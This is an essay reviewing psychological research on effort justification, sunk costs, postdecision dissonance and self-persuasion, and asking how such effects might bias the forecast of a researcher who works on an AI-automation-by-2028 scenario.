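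A researcher can grow more certain every year that she is someone who takes short timelines seriously, while still giving a 15% probability to automation by the end of 2028. Bem's theory is most plausible for beliefs about oneself, like the first of these, because a person's behaviour is evidence about that person. For self-perception to raise her forecast, she would also have to infer "this is likely" from "I take this seriously". Colleagues who call her a "short-timelines person" could make that inference easier, because the phrase describes both her work and her forecast.

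### What moving city might tell her

Suppose the researcher with the 15% credence has moved city and changed field to work on the 2028 scenario. She never settled on an exact number. "About 15%" is her summary of a feeling that could equally well mean 10% or 20%. Looking back, she thinks she would have had a 60% chance of making such a large move if she had believed 20%, but only a 20% chance if she had believed 10%. The move then makes the higher figure three times as plausible as the lower one, and her summary becomes

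0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%.

Her credence has risen by 2.5 points without her learning anything about AI. Inferring a belief from behaviour can shift a vague credence more than a precise one. If she had originally put the probability between 14% and 16%, the same reasoning would have raised her estimate only to 15.5%.

Her mistake is in the 60% and the 20%. By her expected-value calculation, the project was worth choosing at 10% as well as at 20%, so she would have moved either way. If she remembers this, she won't treat the move as evidence for 10% or for 20%, and she will stay at 15%.

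Someone who has forgotten what she used to think can reasonably infer it from her old decisions, and if she once had good evidence for 20%, she may arrive at that estimate again. She makes a mistake if she overlooks the other reasons for a decision. For the researcher, these might include the calculation, a friend in the new city or boredom with her old field.

Specialists can usually recall a great deal about their subject, and Wood's results suggest that this should make them less likely than students to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. But the students who resisted the influence of payment could recall information that mostly pointed one way. A researcher may know many facts about AI progress that point in both directions, and still have only a vague idea of what probability they add up to. Chaiken and Baldwin measured how well an attitude held together, and by that measure she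 might count as having a poorly formed view.

### When the original reason fades

Her reasons for taking the job should protect her only while she remembers them. She might review the calculation carefully in the month she decides and then not look at it again for three years, while she sees the evidence of her behaviour every working day.

In a 1981 study by Russell Fazio, paying people for a task did not reduce their liking for it if the experimenter reminded them that they had previously done it for nothing. Reminding people of their past behaviour can therefore stop them from inferring their attitudes from their present behaviour, though this reminder was about an earlier action rather than an earlier reason.

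Albarracín and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*, came closer to the opposite case, in which people know what they did but not why. In the first of four experiments, 36 students with neutral views on compulsory final exams watched phrases flash on a screen too briefly to read. After each flash they pressed a key for "yes" or "no" by intuition. A computer then told them which campus policies they had unconsciously voted for. The feedback on exams was false. A random half of the students were told they had supported the exams, and the other half were told they had opposed them.

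Across the experiments, this feedback often shifted students' attitudes and their later votes in the same direction. It did so partly by changing their judgements of the exams' consequences, including how likely and how desirable they were. It also had an effect independent of those judgements, as Bem would expect if people concluded that they must approve of what they had done. The effect on judged consequences is more worrying for forecasters, because it suggests that learning about one's own past behaviour can affect beliefs about the world.

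The cover story may have made the effect unusually strong. The experimenters told students that the procedure revealed their unconscious feelings, which gave them a reason to treat the result as information about themselves. A researcher who has forgotten her calculation has no authority telling her what her career change means, and she also has far more behaviour to explain than a few key presses.

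None of these experiments followed people for years, so they can't show how quickly a reason for acting fades or whether belief rises as it does. Bem and McConnell's finding is some cause for concern, because people who remember their old view as similar to their new one won't notice the change. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down both the number and the calculation. But after three years of news, a researcher who wrote down 15% still has to form a new credence, which may be as vague as the first one was.

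An experiment could test this protection by randomly assigning half of a group of AI researchers to reread their original reasons for taking their jobs just before giving an annual forecast, and the other half just after. If forgetting those reasons causes drift, the first half should give lower probabilities to the scenarios they work on.

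## Painful initiations and self-built furniture: effort justification

After the researcher with the 15% credence decides to change field, preparing for the 2028 scenario takes years of work, and she may give up evenings, holidays and a better salary for it. If people justify effort in the way psychologists have proposed, she will come to think more highly of her project because of the work and sacrifices it took.

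Everyday examples are poor evidence for effort justification. Clubs that are hard to join often have devoted members, but only people who badly want to join will put up with the entry requirements, so selection could explain their devotion.

### An embarrassing test and a dull discussion

In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. To be admitted, women in the severe condition had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter. Women in the mild condition read aloud five words that were related to sex but not obscene. The remaining women joined without a test.

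Each woman then put on headphones and listened to what she thought was a live meeting of her new group. It was a recording that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as possible. Three students mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished while talking about the sexual behaviour of lower animals. Afterwards the women rated the discussion on nine scales and the members on eight, all from 0 to 15.

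| Group | Average rating of the discussion | Average rating of the members |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mild test | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Severe test | 10.8 | 12.2 |

On all the scales combined, the severe group rated the meeting about 0.73 standard deviations higher than the mild group did. With only 21 women in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.35. Exclusions are less of a worry here than in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment because Aronson and Mills excluded only two women, one who refused the test and one who became suspicious.

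Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance. A woman who has embarrassed herself to hear a worthless discussion can tell herself that the test was not so bad or that the discussion was better than it seemed. If the test was severe, she can't easily play it down, so she comes to think better of the discussion. A mild test is easy to dismiss, which would explain why it made no difference.

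### Electric shocks and the remaining rivals

The test and the discussion were both about sex, which allows other explanations. The explicit passages may have aroused the women and made them more interested in the subject. Or they may have dreaded more embarrassment and felt relieved when the members talked drily about animals.

Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, used electric shocks instead. Some participants received the shocks as a test for joining a group, and others received the same shocks as part of what seemed to be an unrelated experiment. Severe shocks led to higher ratings of the group's discussion than mild ones only when the shocks were a test for joining. This suggests that the higher ratings didn't come from arousal or from relief that the pain was over, since either should have made a dull discussion sound better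 in both cases.

Pride remains a possible explanation. Norton and colleagues later pointed out that everyone who took the test in these experiments succeeded in joining, so the experiments could not separate the effect of suffering from the effect of succeeding at something difficult.

Another possible explanation is that a stressful initiation makes people seek closeness with others, which then makes them like the group. Kamau's *Severe initiation into a group* describes a continuing dispute between this account and the dissonance account. The shock experiment doesn't clearly exclude the closeness explanation, because someone who suffers in order to join a group has more reason to look to its members for comfort than someone who suffers for an unrelated purpose. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001) tested the two accounts on newcomers to two Dutch student organisations, one with a severe initiation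 and the other with a milder one, each lasting three to four weeks. These initiations are closer to the demands of a career than an hour in a laboratory is, but students chose which organisation to join, so selection could again explain any difference.

If people are justifying their effort, paying them should matter, because the money already justifies it. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) repeated Aronson and Mills's experiment with 70 people and rewarded about half of them for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people had received the reward, but each of the four groups had only about 17 people, too few to measure such a difference precisely.

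### Boxes, origami and Lego

Researchers have since studied a milder form of effort. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) is named after the Swedish company whose customers assemble their own furniture. In the first experiment, some of 52 students built a plain storage box from a kit, while the others inspected an identical ready-built box. All of them then bid for their box with their own money. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the box is worth to them.

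The table includes three more experiments. The experimenters compared the bids in the last column with those of the people in the second column.

| Item | What the bidder had done | Average bid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | Built it | $0.78 | $0.48, from people with a ready-built box |
| Origami | Folded it | $0.23 | $0.05, from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set | Nothing (ready-built) | $0.32 | $0.26, for a partner's set |
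| Lego set | Built it | $0.84 | $0.42, for a partner's set |
| Lego set | Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29, for a partner's set |
| Storage box | Stopped two steps before the end | $0.59 | $1.46, from people who finished |

People who folded origami frogs and cranes bid nearly as much for their own as others bid for an expert's, for which the average bid was 27 cents. Norton and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that labour raises value only when people complete the job.

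The evidence for that "only" is weak. People who took their Lego apart still bid 14 cents more for their own set than for their partner's, compared with 6 cents among people who had built nothing, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference between the groups was real. The experiment with unfinished boxes had 39 participants and lacked a comparison group that had done no work. It showed that people pay less for an unfinished box than for a finished one, which would be true even if their effort had added value to both.

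If completion does matter, the researcher may overvalue each of the papers and tests of AI systems that she finishes every few months. But she will not know until the end of 2028 whether the scenario she has been preparing for will happen, and much of her effort until then will resemble the unfinished box.

### Effort or ownership

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, also found that people would pay more for something they had assembled. Their results suggested that the cause was psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. This explanation differs from effort justification, because people can feel that something is theirs after very little work.

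Experiments on children also cast doubt on the role of effort. In *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018), Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood gave 128 children aged five and six the parts of a foam monster. Half had to attach ten pieces, and the other half had to attach only five because the experimenters had already attached the rest. The children then divided coins between toys to show how much each was worth. Those who had done more work did not value their monsters more highly. The researchers acknowledged that building a monster is fun, so the children may not have thought of the extra pieces as extra effort.

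In the next study, Marsh and colleagues told 64 children that they could not take their monsters home. The children still raised their valuation of the monster they had built by 0.92 coins on average, while their valuation of an identical monster hardly changed. Legal ownership therefore can't be the whole explanation. Marsh and colleagues suggested that people treat what they make as an extension of themselves.

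Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) favoured the ownership account in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, a preregistered study of 128 British and Indian children. They argued that children can feel something is theirs without being allowed to keep it. They expected British children to value a monster less if they had made it with a classmate, but found no such reduction in either country. They did not measure feelings of ownership, so the study doesn't settle whether those feelings cause the effect. If adults are similar, working in a team would not protect the researcher from overvaluing her project.

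Pelled's doctoral thesis, *When labor leads to persuasion* (University of Wisconsin, 2023), pooled 45 studies of self-made products. People who had put in effort valued the product about 0.57 standard deviations more highly. The pattern of results suggested that weaker ones had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.38. The effect varied a great deal between studies and was larger where making the product also produced a stronger feeling of ownership. Pelled raised the possibility that effort matters mainly because it creates that feeling.

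If so, how long a researcher has worked on a project may matter less than whether she thinks of it as her own. Someone who invented a research programme last month could be more biased about it than someone who has spent five years carrying out another person's plan.

### Assembling an argument without believing it

If effort makes people value a text, it might also make them agree with it. The rest of Pelled's thesis tests this in three experiments. Some people read a short text recommending a health practice, while others had to put its scrambled pieces in the right order.

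The first two experiments, with 153 and 95 students, used texts about sunscreen or flossing. Students who had assembled the text thought the editing work deserved more pay, $9.49 against $7.06 in the first experiment and $12.07 against $8.60 in the second. But they agreed with the text slightly less than those who had only read it, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment was larger and varied the amount of effort. Pelled gave 534 American adults a text about sunscreen to read, to assemble from a few pieces, or to assemble from many. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average support for using sunscreen was 5.50, 5.48 and 5.41 respectively.

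Pelled nevertheless concluded that effort had increased agreement. It argued that people who did more assembling rated the text as better written and more believable, and that people who rated it more highly agreed with it more. Both links appear in the data. But among people who rated the text equally well, those who had done more work agreed with it less, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. The overall averages matter most for judging whether effort changes belief, and they show no increase in agreement.

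For the two assembly groups combined, the averages imply an effect between about −0.23 and 0.14 standard deviations. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 points, the top of that range would add less than 2 points to the researcher's credence. This is only partly reassuring, because most participants already approved of sunscreen, which left less room for their support to rise. They also spent only minutes on the task, and arranged someone else's arguments rather than thinking of their own.

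### Important if true

None of these studies directly measured belief drift, because none measured how likely people thought something was to happen. Even the sunscreen experiments mainly measured whether people thought a practice was good or desirable, and the other studies measured liking or price.

For the researcher, value and probability are separate numbers. If years of effort lead her to value her project at 6 units in the 2028 world instead of 4, then at a credence of 15% it is worth

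0.15 × 6 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 1.33 units,

up from 1.03. She has justified her sacrifices without changing her forecast. She can tell herself that the work would be enormously important if the scenario came true, and still think that it probably won't.

This can distort her decisions even though no drift has occurred. With the original figure of 4, she should leave once her credence falls below about 9%, but with the inflated figure of 6 she will stay until it falls below about 5.5%. If new evidence lowered her credence to 7%, she would report that number honestly and remain in a job she should leave.

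A colleague who sees only her enthusiasm could easily mistake it for belief, because the project would also be worth 1.33 units if she still valued success at 4 but had raised her credence to about 24%. To tell the two cases apart, the colleague would have to ask her separately how likely the scenario is and how much good the project would do if the scenario happened.

Another way to tell attachment from a change in belief is to ask the researcher about other people's projects. In the experiments where children could not keep the monsters, they came to value the one they had built more highly, but not its identical twin. If the researcher has merely become attached to her own work, she should similarly be no more enthusiastic than before about a rival team's preparations for 2028. If her credence has risen, she should value those preparations more too, because they would also be useful if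 automation comes by that date.

### How value could become probability

The higher value could lead to a higher credence if she stopped keeping the two numbers apart. After a few years she may remember that the project is clearly worth doing but forget her forecast. If she then tries to reconstruct it, and still remembers the original 4, she could conclude that she must have given the scenario about 24%.

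Her probability for the scenario could also rise if she could not easily justify her effort by raising her estimate of the project's value. Aronson and Mills assumed that people change whichever thought is easier to change. Her value estimate of 4 is rough, and nobody can check it before the scenario happens, whereas colleagues may question her 15% probability whenever new evidence appears. We should therefore expect her to raise the value first in most cases. The probability would be easier to change if her field agreed on how useful such projects are but still disagreed widely about timelines.

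Finally, she may persuade herself while defending the project to funders. Any rise in her credence would then come from her arguments, and her effort would only have led her to make them.

A little evidence suggests that making something can affect factual judgements. Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold origami cranes and guess what the average student would bid for them. They guessed 21 cents, but other people in the main experiment had bid only 5 cents for amateur origami. The researchers didn't ask anyone who hadn't folded a crane to guess, so the error may have had nothing to do with effort. The students were also judging the quality of their own work, which is different from predicting an event that their work can't influence.

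In 1961, Ruby Yaryan and Festinger studied a situation closer to the researcher's in *Preparatory Action and Belief in the Probable Occurrence of Future Events*. They had people prepare for a test they might have to take, and those who prepared harder thought it more likely that they would have to take it. Experimenters who expect this result may unintentionally encourage it, and Cooper, Eisenberg and colleagues (1967) studied experimenters' expectations together with effort in *The effect of experimenter expectancy and preparatory effort on belief*.

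The participants may also have reasoned that nobody would make them work so hard for a test that was unlikely to take place. This would be sensible, because the people who assigned the preparation also controlled the test. An AI researcher can draw a similar conclusion only if the people who set her workload know something about the scenario that she does not. This could be true at a leading AI company, where managers have seen unreleased systems. At an independent organisation, where she chose the project and sets her own hours, how much she has worked is no evidence about when AI research will be automated.

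## Racetrack bettors and failing investments: belief after commitment

Someone who bets on a horse commits money to an outcome that she can't influence and that may well not happen. The researcher with the 15% credence has made a similar commitment with her career, since one person's preparations have little effect on when AI research will be automated. The experiments on initiations and self-built furniture mostly measured how much people liked something or would pay for it, but an interviewer at a racetrack can ask bettors how likely their horse is to win.

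### Before and after the betting window

In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster reported interviewing 141 people who bet $2 on a horse to win at a Vancouver racetrack. They asked 69 to rate their horse's chances about 30 seconds before betting, and the other 72 about 30 seconds after. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating was 3.48 before the bet, a little better than "fair", and 4.81 after it, close to "good". Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 times. A second study, at a harness-racing track, gave a similar result.

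Knox and Inkster thought the bettors were reducing dissonance. A person in the queue can still choose another horse or keep her money, but once she has bet, any doubt about the horse conflicts with what she has just done.

Knox and Inkster collected their ratings before and after the bet from different people, whom they did not assign at random to the two groups. Interviewers in the queue could have met some people who wavered and then left without betting, whereas everyone they met afterwards had placed a bet. Retellings can give the impression that each bettor was asked twice. *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007), for example, quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini describing bettors as "much more confident" just after placing a bet than just before.

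Dropouts alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If we treat the medians as averages and suppose that nobody changed their opinion of their horse, about 35% of the people in the queue would have had to give the lowest possible rating and then leave without betting. That is hard to believe of people seconds from the window. Late switches to a more promising horse, or a last look at the odds, may also have contributed.

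Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they agreed to play one of several games of chance. The results strongly supported Knox and Inkster. The results also make learning a less plausible explanation, because a player at a game of chance has no new information about a horse or jockey to consider.

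Festinger's theory also predicts that a more important decision will produce more dissonance, and so a larger change in confidence. *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance* (Stevick, Martin and Showalter, 1991) tested this on 129 bettors at a racetrack in Charleston, West Virginia, some of whom bet less than 5 dollars and others more. People were again more confident after betting than before, but those who bet more were not detectably more confident than those who bet less.

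The study found no link between confidence and the size of the bet, but this counts only slightly against dissonance theory. With 129 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and 5 dollars means more to some bettors than to others. People who are sure of their horse should also bet more on it, so we would expect some link even without dissonance. Finding none suggests that the comparison was not very sensitive.

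If the size of the commitment doesn't matter, the researcher's credence would rise when she accepted the job and then stay about the same, however many years she put in. If it does matter, each new commitment could raise her credence further. The racetrack studies can't show which is true, because nobody interviewed the bettors again.

Many bettors may also choose for a different reason than she does. A bettor who picks the likely winner relies on the horse's chances being good, but one who backs a horse at 20 to 1 needs only about a 5% chance of winning to break even, just as the researcher needs a credence of only about 9%. If people who back long shots for the payout also become more confident after betting, that would be more worrying for her than a similar change in people who back favourites.

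### Staw's failing divisions

A racetrack bettor finds out within minutes whether she was right. Researchers and managers often get bad news slowly, while they can still decide whether to continue. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) studied what people do in that situation.

He had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive 10 million dollars for research and development, and the other half read that someone else had already chosen. Some students then learned that the chosen division had since done well, and others that it had done badly. They all then split another 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

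Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about 13 million dollars of the new money. The other three groups gave the previously favoured division between 8 and 9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course of action when they are responsible for it, because they want to justify their earlier decision. The experiment tested persistence rather than belief, since the students did not estimate any probabilities.

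Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2022) reported mixed results, and they found no evidence in the first of their two experiments that the effect was stable over time. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's findings.

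Even where the effect appears, self-justification may not be the cause. In 2009 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues pointed out that people who choose a division usually prefer it, while people who inherit someone else's choice often would have picked the other one. The first group may keep investing because they still think their division is better. This is another selection effect, even though the experiment assigns responsibility at random. When the team accounted for people's initial preferences, the effect of responsibility disappeared.

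*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) tested both explanations with real money. In the first experiment, 51 people in Germany played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. They could pay to reveal up to five cards, at a price that doubled each time, or quit and keep their remaining points. In half the rounds, the computer had already made the first one to four payments for them. At the same odds of losing, players were generally more likely to continue if they had made the earlier payments themselves. In two further experiments, responsibility still affected players' decisions after the researchers accounted for their preferences, and it made those decisions worse.

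Lack of responsibility also caused mistakes by making players more likely to give up on good hands. Players in the first experiment also quit more often as a round went on, even though they had more points at stake. This may be because each card required more points than the last, but their quitting still shows that people do not always become less willing to quit as their investment grows.

### An aircraft that radar cannot see

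Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked directly whether past spending changes people's estimates of success. In their best-known scenario, an airline has spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor begins selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students who imagined being the company's president, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. In another version, an employee suggests spending $1 million to start developing such a plane from scratch, and only 10 of 60 students agreed.

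Arkes and Blumer then gave the two versions to new students and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The 76 students who read about the nearly finished plane gave an average of 41, and the 82 who read about the unbuilt one gave an average of 34. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant.

Arkes and Blumer concluded that a sunk cost makes people too optimistic, but some of the difference in estimates may be reasonable. A company that has completed 90% of a plane has learned that it can build most of one, and can probably bring it to market sooner. In another experiment, they gave the unbuilt plane a budget of 10 million dollars, in case students had expected a cheap and inferior product. Again, only 10 of 60 students would build it. This suggests that expecting an inferior product was not the main reason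 students decided against building the plane, but they did not estimate its chances of success in this experiment.

Other experiments by Arkes and Blumer show sunk costs affecting choices where beliefs about success could hardly matter. In one, students imagined having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for 3 dollars and the other for 5. A friend has cancelled and both dinners are already hot, so one will be thrown away. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the 5-dollar dinner and only 2 the 3-dollar one. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to people's dislike of seeming wasteful. The researcher could continue with her project for the same reason, without thinking that automation had become more likely.

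They also ran a field experiment in which a theatre sold season tickets at full price (15 dollars) or at a randomly assigned discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the result is fragile, but it suggests that the influence of a single payment may fade within a year. A researcher keeps putting in more time, so the influence on her might not fade in the same way.

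### Whether the estimate or the decision comes first

Outside the laboratory, people are often confident in what they have committed to. In a 1988 survey by Arnold Cooper and colleagues, a third of about 3,000 new business owners were certain that their business would succeed, and poorly prepared owners were as confident as well-prepared ones. Optimists may be more likely to start businesses, so the survey doesn't show that owning one makes people optimistic.

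*The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* (Arkes and Hutzel, 2000) sets out three ways in which past spending could lead people both to continue investing and to raise their estimate of the chance of success. Past spending might raise the estimate, which then persuades people to continue. People might instead decide to continue and then raise their estimate to justify the decision. Or past spending might have each effect separately.

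To test the first account, they gave 148 students the story about the plane. Half of them also read that the marketing department, which had been very accurate in the past, put the chance of success at 34%. If people continue only because they have become too optimistic, this information should remove the effect of past spending.

| Information about success | Money already spent? | Chose to invest | Average estimate of success |
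|---|---|---|---|
| 34% chance | Yes | 26 of 37 (70%) | 37% |
| 34% chance | No | 11 of 38 (29%) | 35% |
| None | Yes | 24 of 37 (65%) | 38% |
| None | No | 7 of 36 (19%) | 30% |

Students who read the 34% figure gave similar estimates whether or not the company had already spent money, but they were much more likely to invest if it had. People can therefore continue without inflated confidence, and correcting such confidence may not persuade them to stop. The researcher could forecast accurately and still make a bad decision about her job.

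The second experiment compared the other two accounts. Arkes and Hutzel told 230 students that 10% or 90% of the research money had gone into the plane, and randomly assigned them to estimate its chances before or after deciding about the remaining money. The estimates averaged 50% before the decision and 57% after it. This resembles Knox and Inkster's result, but waverers dropping out can't explain it because the students were randomly assigned. The gap is again about a third of a standard deviation.

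Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people raise their estimates to justify having decided to continue. But more than half of the students decided not to fund the plane, so they had no reason to raise their estimates and, if anything, had reason to lower them. The effect of timing should therefore have depended on what the students chose, but Arkes and Hutzel found no significant evidence that it did. The study may have been too small to detect this. Alternatively, being asked about funding first may make people rate a project more highly whatever they decide, which would not be self-justification.

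Each student estimated the plane's chance of success with the remaining money and without it. The amount already spent barely affected the estimates for a plane that received the money, which were 68% when the company had spent 90% of the budget and 69% when it had spent 10%. For a plane that did not receive the money, the larger outlay raised the estimate from 29% to 51%. This makes sense, because a plane that is 90% funded is more likely to succeed without further help than one that is 10% funded.

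Past spending affected students' decisions more than their estimates. Of the students told that 90% of the money had been spent, 58% chose to continue, compared with 37% of those told that 10% had been spent. Arkes and Hutzel calculated that the amount spent accounted for about 4% of the variation in decisions and 1.6% of the variation in estimates. Much of that 1.6% probably reflects sensible judgements about unfunded planes.

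The students were also estimating whether a project would succeed, which depends partly on how well a company carries it out. The researcher's project could succeed or fail whether or not AI research is automated by the end of 2028, so she might become more confident in her team without changing her forecast for AI. The racetrack is a closer comparison in this respect, because bettors do not train or ride the horse.

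### Years instead of dollars

The researcher has invested mainly time. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that people ignore sunk time more readily than sunk money, perhaps because they are less used to keeping track of it. If he was right, a career should be easier to abandon than a comparable financial investment.

In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 American adults, after reviewers had approved their plan. They measured the effects with a statistic that runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). For two groups of equal size, a value of 0.32 could mean that 66% of one group and 34% of the other chose to continue.

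In the first study, participants imagined choosing between tickets on which they had spent different amounts of money or time. As Soman had found, money influenced their choice more than time did, although the difference was smaller (0.38, compared with 0.61 in the original study).

The second study is closer to a career decision because participants chose which of two projects to work on, with or without an earlier investment in one of them.

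| Earlier investment | Effect in Soman's study | Effect in the replication | 95% interval in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Time | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.42 |

Soman had found almost no effect of sunk time on the choice of project, but Petrov and colleagues found a clear one. The intervals for time and money overlap, so time did not necessarily matter more than money. Teaching people to think about time in economic terms had strengthened the effect of sunk time in Soman's experiment, but it did not do so in the third study.

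The researcher therefore can't assume she will find it easy to write off years of work. Petrov and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which sunk time affected people only once it passed a certain threshold, so studies that ask about a few hours may understate its influence. But all three replicated studies used imaginary scenarios. None of the participants had really given up years of their life, and none estimated how likely anything was to happen.

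### Trust in people who stay the course

People may also persist because persisting makes a good impression. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 429 American adults read about a chief executive whose company had nearly finished a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated the executive about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence if he or she decided to finish the product instead of giving up. The effect on perceived ability was smaller (0.18) and could have been due to chance.

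In the second experiment, 602 people received a small bonus and could pass any part of it to another player, who they believed had made the executive's decision. The researchers tripled the amount passed on, and the other player could return some of it. On average, participants passed 60% of the bonus to players who had persisted and 47% to players who had given up. Dorison and colleagues calculated from the unrounded figures that the persistent players received 29% more.

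The third experiment showed that this trust was partly justified. Among 1,589 people, those who chose to persist went on to return 35% of the money on average, compared with 31% for those who gave up.

Researchers can therefore benefit from persisting even if their beliefs don't change. A funder who values reliability may prefer a researcher who has worked on one scenario for five years to one who has changed direction twice. The first researcher could know this, continue for the sake of her reputation, and still give the scenario a 15% probability.

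The experiments show that observers reward persistence, but not that people persist to earn the reward. In the third experiment, participants who knew that the other player would see their decision were no more likely to persist than those whose decision was private. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even when nobody is watching, but the experiment did not test this.

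The rewards also depend on there having been an earlier investment. In a doctoral thesis that included four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) reported that people rated decision makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident. When there was no earlier investment, people rated those who invested lower than those who did not. Observers seem to admire people for finishing what they started, not for spending money on bad projects in general.

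AI researchers may judge one another differently. In a field where people publish forecasts and revise them in public, someone who abandons a project after bad news could gain respect for it. Dorison and colleagues recommend that organisations build a culture like this, where people can stop without losing trust.

Concern for reputation also makes belief harder to measure. A researcher who tells funders that she now gives her scenario a 25% chance may believe that, or she may privately still put it at 15% and want to seem committed. Arkes and Hutzel acknowledged that their results could reflect either dissonance or a wish to make a good impression. Anonymous forecasts would help separate the two, because they give people less reason to exaggerate.

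### A specialism, a team and a published scenario

Suppose the researcher has spent five years on the 2028 scenario. She has specialised in it, hired four people and published several papers about it. Her credence has now fallen to 5%. At that credence the project is worth 0.68 units and her other option is worth 0.80, so she should leave.

But the calculation may also have changed. After five years of specialising, she might be able to do only 0.65 units of good in another field. She should then stay, because 0.68 is more than 0.65. She can't recover the years she spent specialising, but she should consider how they affect what she can do next. The salaries she has already paid her staff are a sunk cost, but she should also consider that closing the project would disrupt four careers.

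An outsider therefore can't tell from her persistence that she has made a mistake, let alone that she believes in the scenario. Staw's experiment suggests a better test. She can imagine that someone else with her skills took over the team yesterday, and ask whether that person should continue. If she thinks her successor should stop but feels she should continue herself, her responsibility for the original decision is probably influencing her.

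Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy may not be enough to avoid it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had bought non-refundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 economics students who had learned about sunk costs that term, 20 chose the more expensive trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

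Her forecast would be most at risk if she decided to stay first and estimated the probability afterwards. Suppose her other option is still worth 0.80 units, so with a credence of 5% she should leave, but she renews the project anyway. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 points, a shift as large in standard deviations as the difference between Arkes and Hutzel's two groups would add about 4 points. Her credence would then be about 9%, just enough to make the renewal look reasonable, and someone who saw only this later forecast would not notice the error.

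The 4 points are a guess based on students whose estimates about an imaginary plane were near 50%, which left plenty of room to move in either direction. The researcher has much more information than they did. But she has also made a real commitment, and publishing on the scenario may give her a stake in her earlier forecasts, while the students had no stake in the plane.

She can reduce the risk by recording her forecast before each decision about renewing the project, and by having someone outside the team use it to work out whether to continue. Recording it first would prevent her from adjusting it to fit that year's decision, though by then she will have committed to the same scenario many times. The outside calculation addresses a separate risk, that she would continue even with an accurate forecast, as most of Arkes and Hutzel's students did when they knew the plane had only a 34% chance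 of success.

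## Debaters assigned a side at random: self-persuasion

Each time the researcher with the 15% credence renews her project, she has to argue for it in proposals and talks. If the self-persuasion account is right, making these arguments is enough to raise her credence.

In an early experiment on self-persuasion in 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to forecast how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when scientists would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some of them presented arguments on these subjects aloud, while others only took in the same arguments. Joseph reports in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* that the speakers changed their forecasts about cinemas and meat more than the others did. Both groups changed their forecasts about the cold cure by about the same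 amount, but speaking tended to make people more confident in their new estimates.

The speakers and listeners had the same material, so the speakers did not receive better evidence. They may have remembered the arguments better, looked for more of them, or trusted the ones they came up with themselves. *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists these possibilities among others, and notes that not all experiments comparing speakers with listeners had found that the speakers were persuaded more.

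### Fifteen minutes to prepare

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested the idea in preregistered experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 participants came from 58 countries and had more than two years of debating experience on average. They debated 19 motions.

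Before each debate, the organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against the motion. The teams then had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. They answered a short survey just before the debate, argued for about an hour, and answered another survey before they heard who had won.

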